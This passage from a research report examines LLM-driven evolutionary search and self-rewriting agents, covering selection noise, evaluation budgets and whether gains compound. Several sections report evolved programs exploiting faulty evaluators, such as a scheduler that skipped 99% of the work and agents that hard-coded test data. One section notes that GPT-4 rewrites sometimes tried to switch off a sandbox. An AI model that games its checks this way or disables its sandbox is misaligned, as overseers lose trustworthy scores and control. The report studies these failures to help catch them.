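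Much of the best loop's lead also came from one problem, on which a single run produced a 251-fold speedup. Without that problem, the loop's average falls to 1.93. However, the loop cost 27% less than independent sampling for the same number of attempts, because the model used fewer tokens working out the same ideas again. A comparison at equal cost would therefore make the loop look somewhat better.

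The speedup seems to have depended more on how much of the description the model could rewrite than on how it searched. Michailidis and colleagues adapted an earlier system that can only add rules to the existing description, and its average speedup was 1.02. Even the worst of the ten methods for rewriting whole descriptions averaged 1.55. The adapted system also searches differently from those methods, so the freedom to rewrite may not explain the whole gap.

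Most of the successful rewrites used techniques that specialists already knew. For example, in the problem of ordering cars on an assembly line so that no station is overloaded, all 29 runs that produced a faster description used a table of yes-or-no variables for which type of car goes in which position, an approach from the research literature. This may be why independent sampling did so well, since a model that already knows a useful reformulation can propose it without feedback. The uncertainty inequality would be a good test of whether a model can propose useful reformulations. The test would need a checker that accepts any valid function, so that a model could widen the space from four polynomials to eight without a person suggesting it.

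## Whether the winning candidates hold up on new data and repeated runs

A search returns the candidate with the highest score. Unless the scoring is exact, that score is probably partly luck, and the candidate will do worse on new data. Selection noise is the part of the winning score that comes from luck. It affects every method that tries many candidates and keeps the best, including the simple baselines.

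### How much of a winning score is luck

Suppose a search produces 50 equally good prompts, each with a true accuracy of 40%, and scores each one on its own 100 randomly chosen questions. The standard error of each score is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 points. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.25 standard errors above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 51%, and the search shows a gain of 11 points that is pure luck.

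Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If true accuracies have a standard deviation of s and the measurement errors a standard deviation of e, the winner's average lead over the typical candidate is

κ√(s² + e²),

where κ is 2.25 for 50 candidates. A fraction s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that breeders use the same equation to predict how much of a selected animal's advantage will pass to its offspring.

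If s and e are both 4.9 points, the winner appears to lead by 15.6 points, of which 7.8 are real. Using 400 questions instead of 100 halves e, which lowers the apparent lead to 12.3 points but raises the real lead to 9.9.

Scoring every candidate on the same questions also reduces the winner's false lead. If the questions happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, which doesn't affect who wins. Only errors that differ between candidates create selection noise. In the example of 50 equal prompts, if any two prompts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the part that differs has a standard deviation of 4.9 × √0.5 ≈ 3.5 points, and the false lead falls from 11 points to 7.8.

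### Loops that reuse a small set of questions

Hu and Tang measured selection noise in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for up to 20 generations. In each generation, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. The tasks were classifying questions by the type of answer needed, classifying banking queries, and solving grade-school math problems. They wrote down their hypotheses before the main runs.

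With 16 questions for selection, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on 600 held-out ones. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The larger set also led to better instructions for classifying questions, but not for the math problems.

Reported gains were especially misleading when there was little left to gain. When a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from an already good instruction, the average reported gains in loops with 16 questions were 12.5 and 14.1 points on the two classification tasks. Held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and stayed the same on the other. Validation scores inside the prompt optimizers GEPA and MIPROv2 were also inflated.

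Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, such as significance tests or confirming each winner on a second set of questions, did not improve the final instructions overall, even though most rewrites after the first made the instruction worse. This may be because a lucky instruction leaves an inflated score for later ones to beat, which already makes rewrites harder to accept.

Testing on new questions can correct the reported gain, though it doesn't correct the search itself. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop and removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. With errors of that size, the check can expose a false gain of 15 points but can't confirm a real gain of 3.

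### Scaffolds for competition mathematics

Agents are harder to score than prompts because each test can take many model calls. Gideoni and colleagues studied how this affects scaffolds for the AIME mathematics competition. Each scaffold could make up to ten calls per question to a small model, GPT-4.1-nano. They compared ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling, and ADAS, in which a model designs new agents after reading about earlier ones. Independent sampling had 50 evaluations, ShinkaEvolve about 60, and ADAS up to 90.

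Each of the three searches scored its scaffolds three times on the 30 questions from 2024, and its winner then answered the 30 questions from 2025. All three winners scored more than 10 points lower on the 2025 questions. Simple majority votes dropped only about 5 points and beat all three winners on the 2025 questions.

Nobody had picked the majority vote for its 2024 score, so its drop indicates how much harder the 2025 questions were for this model. The winners dropped at least five points more than the vote did, and luck alone could account for about that much. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a score to 0.5 points would take more than 60 passes through the questions, which implies a standard deviation of at least 2.2 points with three passes. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would then score about five points too high. This calculation is based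 on how much a five-answer vote varied, and other scaffolds may vary more or less.

When Gideoni and colleagues evaluated the winning scaffolds ten times instead of three, the one from independent sampling, which had seemed the best of the three, no longer led ShinkaEvolve's. The probability of improvement, the chance that one run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beats one run of independent sampling's, was 0.49. The searches used different models to write scaffolds, so this tie doesn't isolate the effect of evolution. The result for majority voting is more useful because a vote over ten answers uses no more calls than the scaffolds were allowed.

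Gideoni and colleagues propose two remedies. One is an evaluation cascade, which scores every candidate with a few evaluations and then re-evaluates only the best ones with more. For example, running 50 scaffolds three times on 30 questions takes 4,500 question evaluations, and running the top ten another ten times takes 3,000. The total of 7,500 is half of what running all 50 scaffolds ten times would take. Some selection noise remains, since the best of ten equally good scaffolds would still look about 1.9 points better than it is after ten runs.

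The other remedy is to choose by the probability of dominance, which extends the probability of improvement to more than two candidates. A scaffold's probability of dominance is the chance that it scores highest when one recorded run of each scaffold is drawn at random, with ties split. Gideoni and colleagues want to avoid choosing a scaffold whose average depends on rare successes. In their example, one scaffold always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the tenth time. The second scaffold has the higher average, 20.8%, but loses to the first 90% of the time.

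Whether the steady scaffold is better depends on how people will use it. The erratic one has the higher average, so it is better for someone who runs it many times and wants as many correct answers as possible. Most benchmarks also report the average.

With both remedies, independent sampling found a scaffold that held up on the 2025 questions and beat every scaffold chosen without those remedies. But it only did about as well as a simple majority vote over ten answers.

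### Dividing the evaluation budget

In an evolutionary search, scores determine the winner and also guide the model's next proposals. In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much evaluation each purpose needs. They used ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve to design scaffolds for four text benchmarks, with 80 proposals per run and three runs per setting. The table gives average scores on held-out questions. "Cost" is the number of evaluations as a share of the number needed to score all 80 proposals on all 300 search questions.

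| How the search evaluated scaffolds | ShinkaEvolve: score | Cost | AdaEvolve: score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, returning the last working scaffold | 50.4 | 0% | 59.1 | 0% |
| Only at the end, dropping the weakest in rounds | 67.8 | 22% | 64.0 | 23% |
| On a random half of the questions | 69.1 | 42% | 68.9 | 49% |
| By a cascade | 69.5 | 47% | 70.1 | 56% |
| On every question | 69.7 | 84% | 70.9 | 99% |
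| By EvalAlloc, their own method | 70.8 | 44% | 72.3 | 46% |

EvalAlloc scores the first ten scaffolds on every question and uses the results to find 54 questions that separate good scaffolds from bad ones. Later scaffolds answer those 54 and six others. After the search, the leading scaffolds answer more and more questions until one remains. Removing this final stage lowered the average score with ShinkaEvolve by 1.7 points, and choosing the shared questions at random lowered it by 2.9. *AdaEva* (2026) similarly drops weak candidates after a partial evaluation in each generation of an algorithm search.

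The differences among the last four rows are small compared with the variation between runs, so it isn't clear that EvalAlloc beats full evaluation. But the results suggest that a search can skip about half of its evaluations without losing much.

The second row bears more directly on whether feedback helps. The search ran without scores, and Luo and colleagues evaluated scaffolds only when choosing the winner. With ShinkaEvolve, this came within two points of evaluating every scaffold on every question, at about a quarter of the cost, but with AdaEvolve it fell seven points short. Careful selection at the end can therefore replace much of the benefit of feedback during the search, but how much depends on the system.

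Luo and colleagues also confirmed that testing scaffolds on the same questions helps to rank them. They compared pairs of scaffolds whose true scores were within three points of each other, using 60 questions per scaffold. Choosing questions at random for each scaffold ranked 63% of the pairs correctly. Giving all scaffolds the same random questions raised this to 65%, and giving them all the questions that best separated scaffolds raised it to 73%.

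### One run or forty

Re-evaluating a winning candidate shows how good it is, but not whether another search would find one as good. Oved and colleagues therefore ran each of three evolutionary strategies 40 times on each of five tasks. Each run had 200 iterations and used GPT-5 mini to write the programs.

They then calculated the best score one should expect from any smaller number of runs. Sort the 40 final scores from lowest to highest as m₁ to m₄₀. The expected best of k randomly chosen runs is the sum, for j from k to 40, of

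m_j × C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(40, k).

The fraction is the probability that run j is the best of the k, which requires the other k − 1 to come from the j − 1 runs below it. With k = 1 the formula gives the average score, and with k = 40 it gives the best score. Applying the formula to scores from earlier iterations shows whether longer runs or more runs would make better use of a budget.

On Cloudcast, where the task is to plan cheap data transfers between cloud regions, the ranking depends on the number of runs. Scores are in thousandths, and higher is better.

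| Strategy | One run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 (third) | 1.82 (first) |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 (second) | 1.52 (third) |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 (first) | 1.59 (second) |

The leader also changed on the Heilbronn problem, from AdaEvolve to EvoX, but not on the other three tasks. Each figure in the second column comes from one exceptional run, so another 40 runs might produce a different order.

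Ellis and Castro (2026), in *Don't gamble, GAMBLe*, give one reason runs differ widely. Two searches with the same best score so far may have different earlier programs in their prompts, and so different chances of improving. A single run's progress therefore can't show how final scores will vary. Across more than 760 runs of 60 iterations each, no model or search method was best on every problem.

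The order of tasks can also matter. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) tested agents that keep written notes as they work through a series of tasks. Performance fell by 4.5% when the tasks came in a random order, instead of rising by the expected 1.5%.

### High scores from faulty evaluators

In Oved and colleagues' experiment, programs had to order database transactions so that they all finished as soon as possible, and the score was 1,000,000/(1 + finishing time). AdaEvolve's best program got the highest score, 21,277, which was more than four times any earlier result, but it had scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload.

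The evaluator checked that the transactions in a schedule were in a valid order, but not that the schedule included all of them. OpenEvolve's best program, which scored 4,973, left out about 45 of the 300 transactions in the three workloads. EvoX scored lowest, at 4,386, but of the three systems' best programs, only EvoX's scheduled every transaction.

Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the one-transaction shortcut. A study with three runs would have had about a 15% chance of finding it. More runs therefore raise the chance of finding flaws in the evaluator as well as better programs.

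Fresh data and repeated evaluation don't expose a scheduler that skips 99% of the work, because it will finish quickly on any workload. Other searches have found similar gaps.

- In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), a program meant to choose which parts of a model's working memory to keep simply kept all of it. The evaluator hadn't checked the size of the result.
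- *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a program that balanced the load among a model's specialised components by giving 97% of them no weight.

Held-out data catch programs that memorize answers. When *Harmony Harness* (2026) tested the Darwin Gödel Machine on a software security task, the system repeatedly produced agents that hard-coded the distribution of crashes in the search tasks.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an exploit can also disrupt the rest of a search, because a program with an inflated score can be chosen as a parent so often that its trick spreads through the population. To prevent this, the paper has a second agent read each program that passes and exclude suspected exploits from being parents.

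### Independent sampling after an audit

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, an October 2026 follow-up by the same researchers, compares the three strategies with independent sampling. For each task, the researchers sampled 8,000 programs using only the task description. They re-ran programs where necessary to check that each one did the whole task, and applied the same checks to evolution and sampling.

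A proposal in an evolutionary search used 4.6 to 7.2 times as many tokens as an independent sample, depending on the task, because the prompt included earlier programs. The table shows evolution's lead over sampling, with the range across the three strategies.

| Task | Lead with equal proposals | Lead with equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Cloudcast | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
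| Circle packing | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Transaction scheduling, without exploits | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| PRISM, scheduling for language-model servers | 0% | 0% |

Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage over sampling largely disappears once token budgets match and exploits are removed. Auditing for exploits made much more difference than matching tokens. Before the audit, AdaEvolve's best score on transaction scheduling was 5.06 times that of sampling. After the audit, with equal numbers of proposals, it was 1.03 times. Matching tokens then reduced the average lead across all tasks only from 9% to 7%.

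Some small percentage differences matter more than they seem to. In circle packing, a 4% lead separates a sum of radii of about 2.63, which is close to the record, from one of 2.53, and that gap is far larger than any between methods in the $20 comparison. Evolution's scores were also still rising when the comparison ended, while sampling's had nearly levelled off. The results support treating sampling as a strong baseline on four of the tasks, but they don't show that it matches evolution on all of them.

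The audit also casts doubt on the Cloudcast reversal. The task's simulator calculated each plan's cost from network data that the program itself supplied, so a program could understate its costs, and EvoX's top program did. Removing that program lowered EvoX's lead over sampling from 8% to 5%, the same as AdaEvolve's. The two papers describe the same experimental design, so EvoX's rise from last to first may come partly from this flaw.

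### A search with every check

In *EvoRank*, Patel and Patel (2026) applied several checks to one loop, which evolves programs that rank hotels for Expedia customers and scores candidates on a small part of the data. They compared the loop with random search on the same budget, gave the baseline and the discovered programs equal tuning, and re-scored the winners on about 60,000 held-out queries. The main score, NDCG@10, measures how well the first ten results are ordered, with 1 as a perfect score.

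In the first campaign, the model could change only the ranking program's training objective. Scores rose steadily during the search, but on held-out queries the best evolved objective beat its starting version by 0.0002, which is indistinguishable from zero. Random search did at least as well, and an ordinary tuned baseline beat both.

The improvements available were too small for the evaluator to detect. Removing one component of an objective typically changed the score by less than 0.005, while the margin of error during the search was 0.007 to 0.009. Scoring on 6,000 queries instead of 1,600 halved the noise and tripled the gain that survived. Adding expert knowledge to the prompt sped up the search but didn't improve the held-out result.

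In the second campaign, the model could change the whole pipeline, including the data features and the combination of models. Before running the loop, Patel and Patel built one candidate by hand to see if improvements in this larger space would exceed the noise. They required its improvement to exceed the noise by a factor of 2.5, and it did. The table shows the gains over the starting pipeline.

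| Winner | Gain on the selection data | Gain on held-out queries | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | 0.0112 | 0.0074 | 66% |
| Evolved pipeline, run 1 | 0.0138 | 0.0094 | 68% |
| Evolved pipeline, run 2 | 0.0141 | 0.0100 | 71% |
| Evolved pipeline, run 3 | 0.0180 | 0.0130 | 72% |

All three pipelines beat the baseline on the held-out queries. With the full training data, an evolved pipeline scored 0.4490, compared with 0.4349 for the baseline tuned on the small sample. Retuning the baseline on the full data, to make the tuning equal, raised its score to 0.4544, above the pipeline's. The pipeline retook the lead with 0.4619 when it used the baseline's new settings and a second model of similar size.

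This is good evidence that the evolved pipeline is better than the tuned baseline. It is weaker evidence about the search method, because Patel and Patel report the comparison with random search only for the first campaign. Their prompt also included lessons from the winners of a 2013 competition on the same data.

### Fresh data for the baseline too

The tuned baseline in Patel and Patel's table lost about a third of its gain on new queries, much like the evolved pipelines. It was the best of 40 trials, so its score also contained selection noise. Independent sampling also lost more than 10 points in the AIME experiment, even though its candidates had no feedback from earlier scores.

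*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares random search with DSPy, a widely used toolkit for optimizing prompts, on mathematics and law questions with 11 models. One way of reporting results was to score the winner on the same questions used to choose it. Another was to choose the winner on one part of the questions, score it on the rest, and average over repeated splits. The first way gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points higher for both methods in both subjects, so selection noise inflated the scores of random search about as much as those of DSPy.

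The two inflations won't always cancel out, because at equal cost the method with cheaper attempts gets more of them, and so more chances at a lucky score. In the example of equally good prompts with a true accuracy of 40%, the best of 50 scores 11 points too high and the best of 300 about 14 points too high. If an evolutionary search made 50 attempts and independent sampling made 300 for the same money, sampling would appear to win by three points on the selection data, even though neither method was better. Testing only the evolved winner on fresh data would widen sampling's false lead to about 14 points.

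Both winners should therefore answer the same new questions, and the test may need a few hundred of them. If exactly one winner is right on 10% of 400 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(0.1/400) ≈ 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a five-point lead but not a two-point lead.

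## Whether agents that rewrite their own code get better at improving

An agent that rewrites its own code may get better at its tasks without getting better at rewriting. Scoring its work on tasks measures how well it does them. Measuring how well it rewrites requires giving it an agent to rewrite and a fixed budget, then scoring the best version it produces.

An agent's score might rise from 20% to 50% over a self-improvement loop because one of many rewrites happened to be good, because small changes added up, or because each version was better than the last at finding useful changes. The score alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

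The two controls described earlier can separate these explanations. One uses independent rewrites of the original agent. The other uses a fixed rewriter, so the original agent writes every change and the changes accumulate. If the fixed rewriter beats independent rewrites at equal compute, accumulation helps. If the full loop then beats the fixed rewriter, the improved agents are also better at rewriting.

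### An improver applied to itself

STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer built by Zelikman and colleagues, is an early and simple example of an agent that rewrites its own code. It centers on an improver, a program that takes a solution to some task and uses a language model to look for a better one.

1. Write a seed improver. It asks the model for several new versions of a solution, scores each, and returns the best.
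2. Choose a task and a utility, which is a function that scores solutions to the task. The improver can run this function and read a description of it.
3. Define an improver's meta-utility as the average utility of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks.
4. Run the seed improver on its own code, with the meta-utility as the score. The result is a new improver.
5. Run the new improver on its own code in the same way, and repeat for a set number of rounds.

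In symbols, I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L), where I_t is the improver after t rounds, û is the meta-utility, and L is the language model, which never changes.

The meta-utility measures how well an improver handles tasks, but not how well it improves improvers. Zelikman and colleagues point out that the second ability is hard even to define without circularity. They define it through a random process that repeatedly flips a coin with probability λ of landing heads. On heads, the process applies the program to a task and records the score. On tails, the program writes a new version of itself, with this same score as the objective, and the process flips again for the new version. With λ = 0.25, the process applies a program about four times on average, counting the final task. The experiments use the simpler meta-utility.

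The main test task was learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of 10 bits, labeled by whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Some training labels are wrong, and the solution has to predict the labels of new strings. Over five runs with GPT-4, the average score on new instances rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement. With GPT-3.5 the average fell, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. It fell more gradually with Mixtral, an open model.

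One of GPT-3.5's failures shows how improving a task solution differs from improving the improver itself. It sometimes wrote improvers that randomly replaced pieces of text, with a small chance of altering each line. These replacements did little damage to a short task solution, but they broke the improver's own longer code.

STOP needs many model calls because it tests each candidate improver by using it to improve something. In the published code, an improver can request at most 25 responses each time it works on a task, in five batches of five. A round can score 25 candidate improvers on five copies of the task each, which allows up to 25 × 5 × 25 = 3,125 responses. This is close to the roughly 3,000 GPT-4 calls per round that Zelikman and colleagues report.

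They also took one improver from a four-round run and tried it on five new tasks.

| Task | Seed improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a string to a given distance | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas (3-SAT) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network (max-cut) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 59.3% | 81.7% |

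The improved improver is better on every task, and its code suggests that this is simply because it uses best-of-n with more, and more varied, candidates. It requests one batch of candidates at each of three temperatures (a setting that controls how random the responses are), always starting from the original solution, and keeps the best. The seed improver requests a single batch. Zelikman and colleagues did not test the seed improver with three batches, so we can't tell from the table how much varying the temperature added. Other runs produced improvers that do build on earlier candidates, using methods such as beam search and genetic algorithms.

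The STOP researchers came close to running the independent-rewrite control. For a safety study, they had GPT-4 write 10,000 independent rewrites of the seed improver and searched the text for attempts to switch off a sandbox, which they found in 0.42% of cases, but they never ran or scored the rewrites. Scoring 100 of them would have been enough for a fair comparison, because a four-round STOP run scores at most 100 candidate improvers.

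### Designing agents with and without a history

Hu, Lu and Clune introduced ADAS, the agent-design system from the AIME experiment, in 2024. Its designer reads an archive of the code and scores of all earlier agents. The designer itself never changes, so ADAS can get better at designing only by learning from that archive.

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested whether the designer model learns from earlier designs. In each run, GPT-4o designed 30 agents that used GPT-3.5 to answer questions. In one version, the designer received every earlier design, as in ADAS. In another, it received only the seven hand-written agents in the starting library, so its designs were independent of one another. In a third, it received the seven best agents so far. The table shows how the agent with the best training score did on held-out questions, averaged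 over three runs.

| Questions | Best hand-written agent | Designer sees everything | Designer ignores its earlier designs | Designer sees the best seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading comprehension | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM, mathematics in several languages | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
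| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The designer did worse with its full history than without it on all four sets of questions. Most of the average gap comes from MGSM, and the average gap on the other three is only 1.3 points. With three runs, that smaller gap could easily be luck, but there is no sign here that the history helped.

Showing the designer only the best agents worked better than showing it all of them. El and colleagues conclude that this form of evolution improves on independent design. The training scores support this, as the average of the top 15 agents rose from 51.2 to 53.1. But the single best agent gained only 0.3 points in training and did slightly worse on held-out questions.

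The designed agents also cost more per question than the hand-written ones. El and colleagues included the cost of the search and asked when a designed agent would have a lower cost per correct answer than a hand-written one, a version of the break-even calculation described earlier. On DROP and MMLU, agents from independent design broke even after about 15,000 questions. In every other case, they found that the designed agents would never recover the cost of the search.

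These are old models, and a stronger designer might make better use of a long history. The comparison also matches the number of agents rather than the dollars spent. That favours the designer that sees the full history, because its prompts get longer and cost more with each new agent.

### Deep rewriting against shallow edits

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wenyi Wang and others, tackles a related problem in self-modifying agents. An agent with a high score may be a poor starting point for further changes, so the system judges each agent by how well all its descendants have done. If an agent and its descendants have solved n_s problems and failed n_f, the system draws a random number from a distribution with mean

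(1 + n_s)/(2 + n_s + n_f).

It draws a random number for each agent in the archive and expands the agent with the highest number. Draws for an agent with few results come from a wider distribution, so that agent still has a chance of being chosen.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) ran this selection rule alongside something close to the independent-rewrite control. They started with a simple coding scaffold that writes a solution, runs the tests and retries once. In each run, the model wrote 96 edits, half to the original scaffold and half to scaffolds one edit away from it, so no result was more than two edits from the original. The edit that scored best on a small set of problems was one candidate for the final agent.

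Under the Huxley-Gödel rule, the agent instead made 144 or 176 rewrites in sequence, depending on the benchmark, and each could build on any earlier one. The benchmarks were HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, and Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. The table gives held-out scores averaged over twelve runs.

| Setting | Original scaffold | Best of 96 shallow edits | Huxley-Gödel rule | Share of the gain from shallow edits |
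|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3 | 85.1 | 86.5 | 2.8/4.2 = 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4 | 60.6 | 64.0 | 3.2/6.6 = 48% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2 | 82.8 | 85.1 | 1.6/3.9 = 41% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0 | 24.2 | 25.7 | 2.2/3.7 = 59% |

The best shallow edit therefore recovered between 41% and 67% of the gain, with a smaller budget. The shallow search scored 96 edits four times each on 16 problems, for a total of 6,144 evaluations. That is 72% of the 8,496 that the Huxley-Gödel rule used on HumanEval+ and 66% of the 9,280 it used on Polyglot. The shallow search's selection was also noisier, because it chose a winner using 16 problems, while the Huxley-Gödel rule used 48 or 64. With equal budgets and equally careful selection, the shallow search would probably have recovered more of the gain.

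Deeper rewriting may still bring a real benefit. The Huxley-Gödel rule is ahead in all four settings, by 1.4 to 3.4 points. Based on the variation between runs, two of those gaps are about twice their standard error and the other two are smaller.

Darzi and colleagues also tested their own method, using the same total number of evaluations as the Huxley-Gödel rule. It uses the 96 shallow edits to fit a formula that predicts an edit's score from its text, then uses the formula to choose each of only 24 further rewrites. It scored higher than the Huxley-Gödel rule in all four settings, by 0.1 to 2.7 points, but the gap they analysed most closely, 1.9 points with GPT-4o on HumanEval+, has an interval from −0.9 to 4.7, which includes zero. So a search that spent about two-thirds of its budget or more on shallow edits did at least as well as one that could go deeper from the start.

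This is decent evidence about whether gains accumulate, but not much evidence about whether they compound. The model makes each edit in response to a short, fixed instruction, and the scaffold it revises is small, so improving the scaffold can do little to make the model a better editor.

### Whether an improved agent is a better rewriter

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that solves coding tasks also edits its own code, so it has an opportunity to get better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds. Their controls remove one part of it at a time. The original agent scored 20.0% on SWE-bench and 14.0% on the subset of Polyglot used in the search.

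| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Agents that could still edit code | Cost of a SWE-bench run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% | $22,000 |
| Fixed rewriter | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% | $10,000 |
| No archive, always rewriting the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% | $10,000 |
| Archive, always rewriting the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported | not reported |

The fixed rewriter, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a version of ADAS, gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. About 60% of the improvement therefore didn't require an improved agent to do the rewriting. The remaining 40% is the best evidence from this system that agents that are better at coding are also better at modifying themselves.

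The share of working agents suggests how better coding carries over to better self-improvement. In the full system, another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a failed task and proposes a change, which the agent then implements. A better coding agent can therefore help mainly by making the change without breaking anything. In 80 rounds, the full system produced about 41 working agents (51.3%), while the fixed rewriter produced about 26. The full system therefore also had more chances of finding a good agent.

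The costs were far from equal. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, and agents that fail an initial check skip most of the tests. The full system probably cost more because more of its agents worked and more of them qualified for extra testing. The $22,000 it cost would have paid for two complete runs of the fixed rewriter, with the better result counted. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is worth the extra money, and the fixed rewriter's gains tapered off early. That is a reason to expect the full system to do better at equal cost, but it doesn't show that it would.

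The choice of which agent to rewrite may also matter. A version that always rewrote the best agent scored below the full system by about as much as the version with a fixed rewriter did. The full system gives each agent a selection weight that rises with its score and falls with its number of working offspring. With no offspring, an agent that scores 50% has a weight of 0.5, and one that scores 20% has a weight of about 0.05. After nine working offspring, the first agent's weight also falls to 0.05, so the two are about equally likely to be chosen. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

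### Measuring the ability to improve

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that decides what to change. *Hyperagents* lets the agent edit that procedure too. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that rewrites the whole program, including itself.

On coding, this made little difference. The system improved from 14% to 34% on the Polyglot subset, compared with 14% to 38% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The gains were larger on two tasks that don't resemble programming: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing the reward function with which a simulated robot learns to move. Each method had 100 rounds and five runs, and the table shows median scores on held-out tasks.

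| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Fixed rewriter | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents clearly beat the fixed rewriter, but their differences from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine aren't statistically significant. Part of their lead over the fixed rewriter comes from a very poor starting point. The initial agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, and in a typical run the fixed rewriter never corrected the format.

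The next experiment directly tests how well a rewriter improves agents, which few studies have done. The rewriter gets an initial agent for a new task and is allowed 50 rewrites. The measure, improvement@50, is the gain in held-out score from the initial agent to the best new one. The rewriter stays fixed during the test, so it can't benefit from improving itself.

The new task was to grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The original rewriter had a median improvement@50 of zero, with an interval from 0 to 0.13. Hyperagents from the earlier runs on papers and robots achieved a large gain, even though they had never worked on grading. A further test indicated that nearly all of this gain came from their rewriting part rather than their task-solving part. Rewriters from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine achieved almost no gain.

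This is the most direct evidence so far that a loop can improve the ability to improve, and it goes beyond the reading of code changes described at the start of the report. But the initial rewriter could hardly improve anything. The initial grader also scored zero because of its output format, so a rewriter that had learned to check the format would have a large advantage. Sustained compounding would require making a good rewriter better, which is much harder than making a useless one useful. The paper does not claim self-accelerating improvement.

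The comparisons match the number of rewrites but not the compute used. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents that fail an early test skip the remaining ones, so a method that produces more working agents also runs more tests.

### The strongest case for a loop

Weco AI's AIDE² has stronger evidence of a good final product than the other systems here. Srikanth and colleagues started with a stripped-down research agent and graded each rewrite by its average score on machine learning, optimization and agent-design tasks, using data hidden from the agent. Over 99 rewrites, seven of which the system accepted, the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's human-built agent, which took two years to build, scored 0.749. Two more complete runs also made progress, accepting two and four rewrites.

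Some of the rise to 0.778 could be selection noise, but results on four benchmarks the search did not use show that most of it is real.

| Benchmark | First agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, programming contests | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench, Kaggle contests | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench, machine learning research | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
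| WeatherBench 2, weather forecasting | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent's lead over the human-built one is large on ALE-Bench and WeatherBench 2 (a single task with three runs), modest on MLE-Bench and negligible on FML-Bench. Most of the improvement happened by step 47, and only ALE-Bench shows a clear gain after that.

Much of the progress came from using a fixed budget better. The first agent put its entire history into every prompt, so its prompts kept growing until some runs exceeded the model's limit. The final agent used a short summary instead, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run and left money for more attempts. It also divided its attempts among five strategies and regularly tried a new strategy on its best solution, whereas the first agent always worked on whichever solution scored highest.

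These gains mostly carried over to other models. On ALE-Bench, with $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the final agent, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the first agent. On MLE-Bench, however, Fable 5 did about equally well in both agents.

But the main run used a fixed rewriter, so it did not test compounding. The human-built agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote all 99 rewrites, and the agents it improved never did any rewriting.

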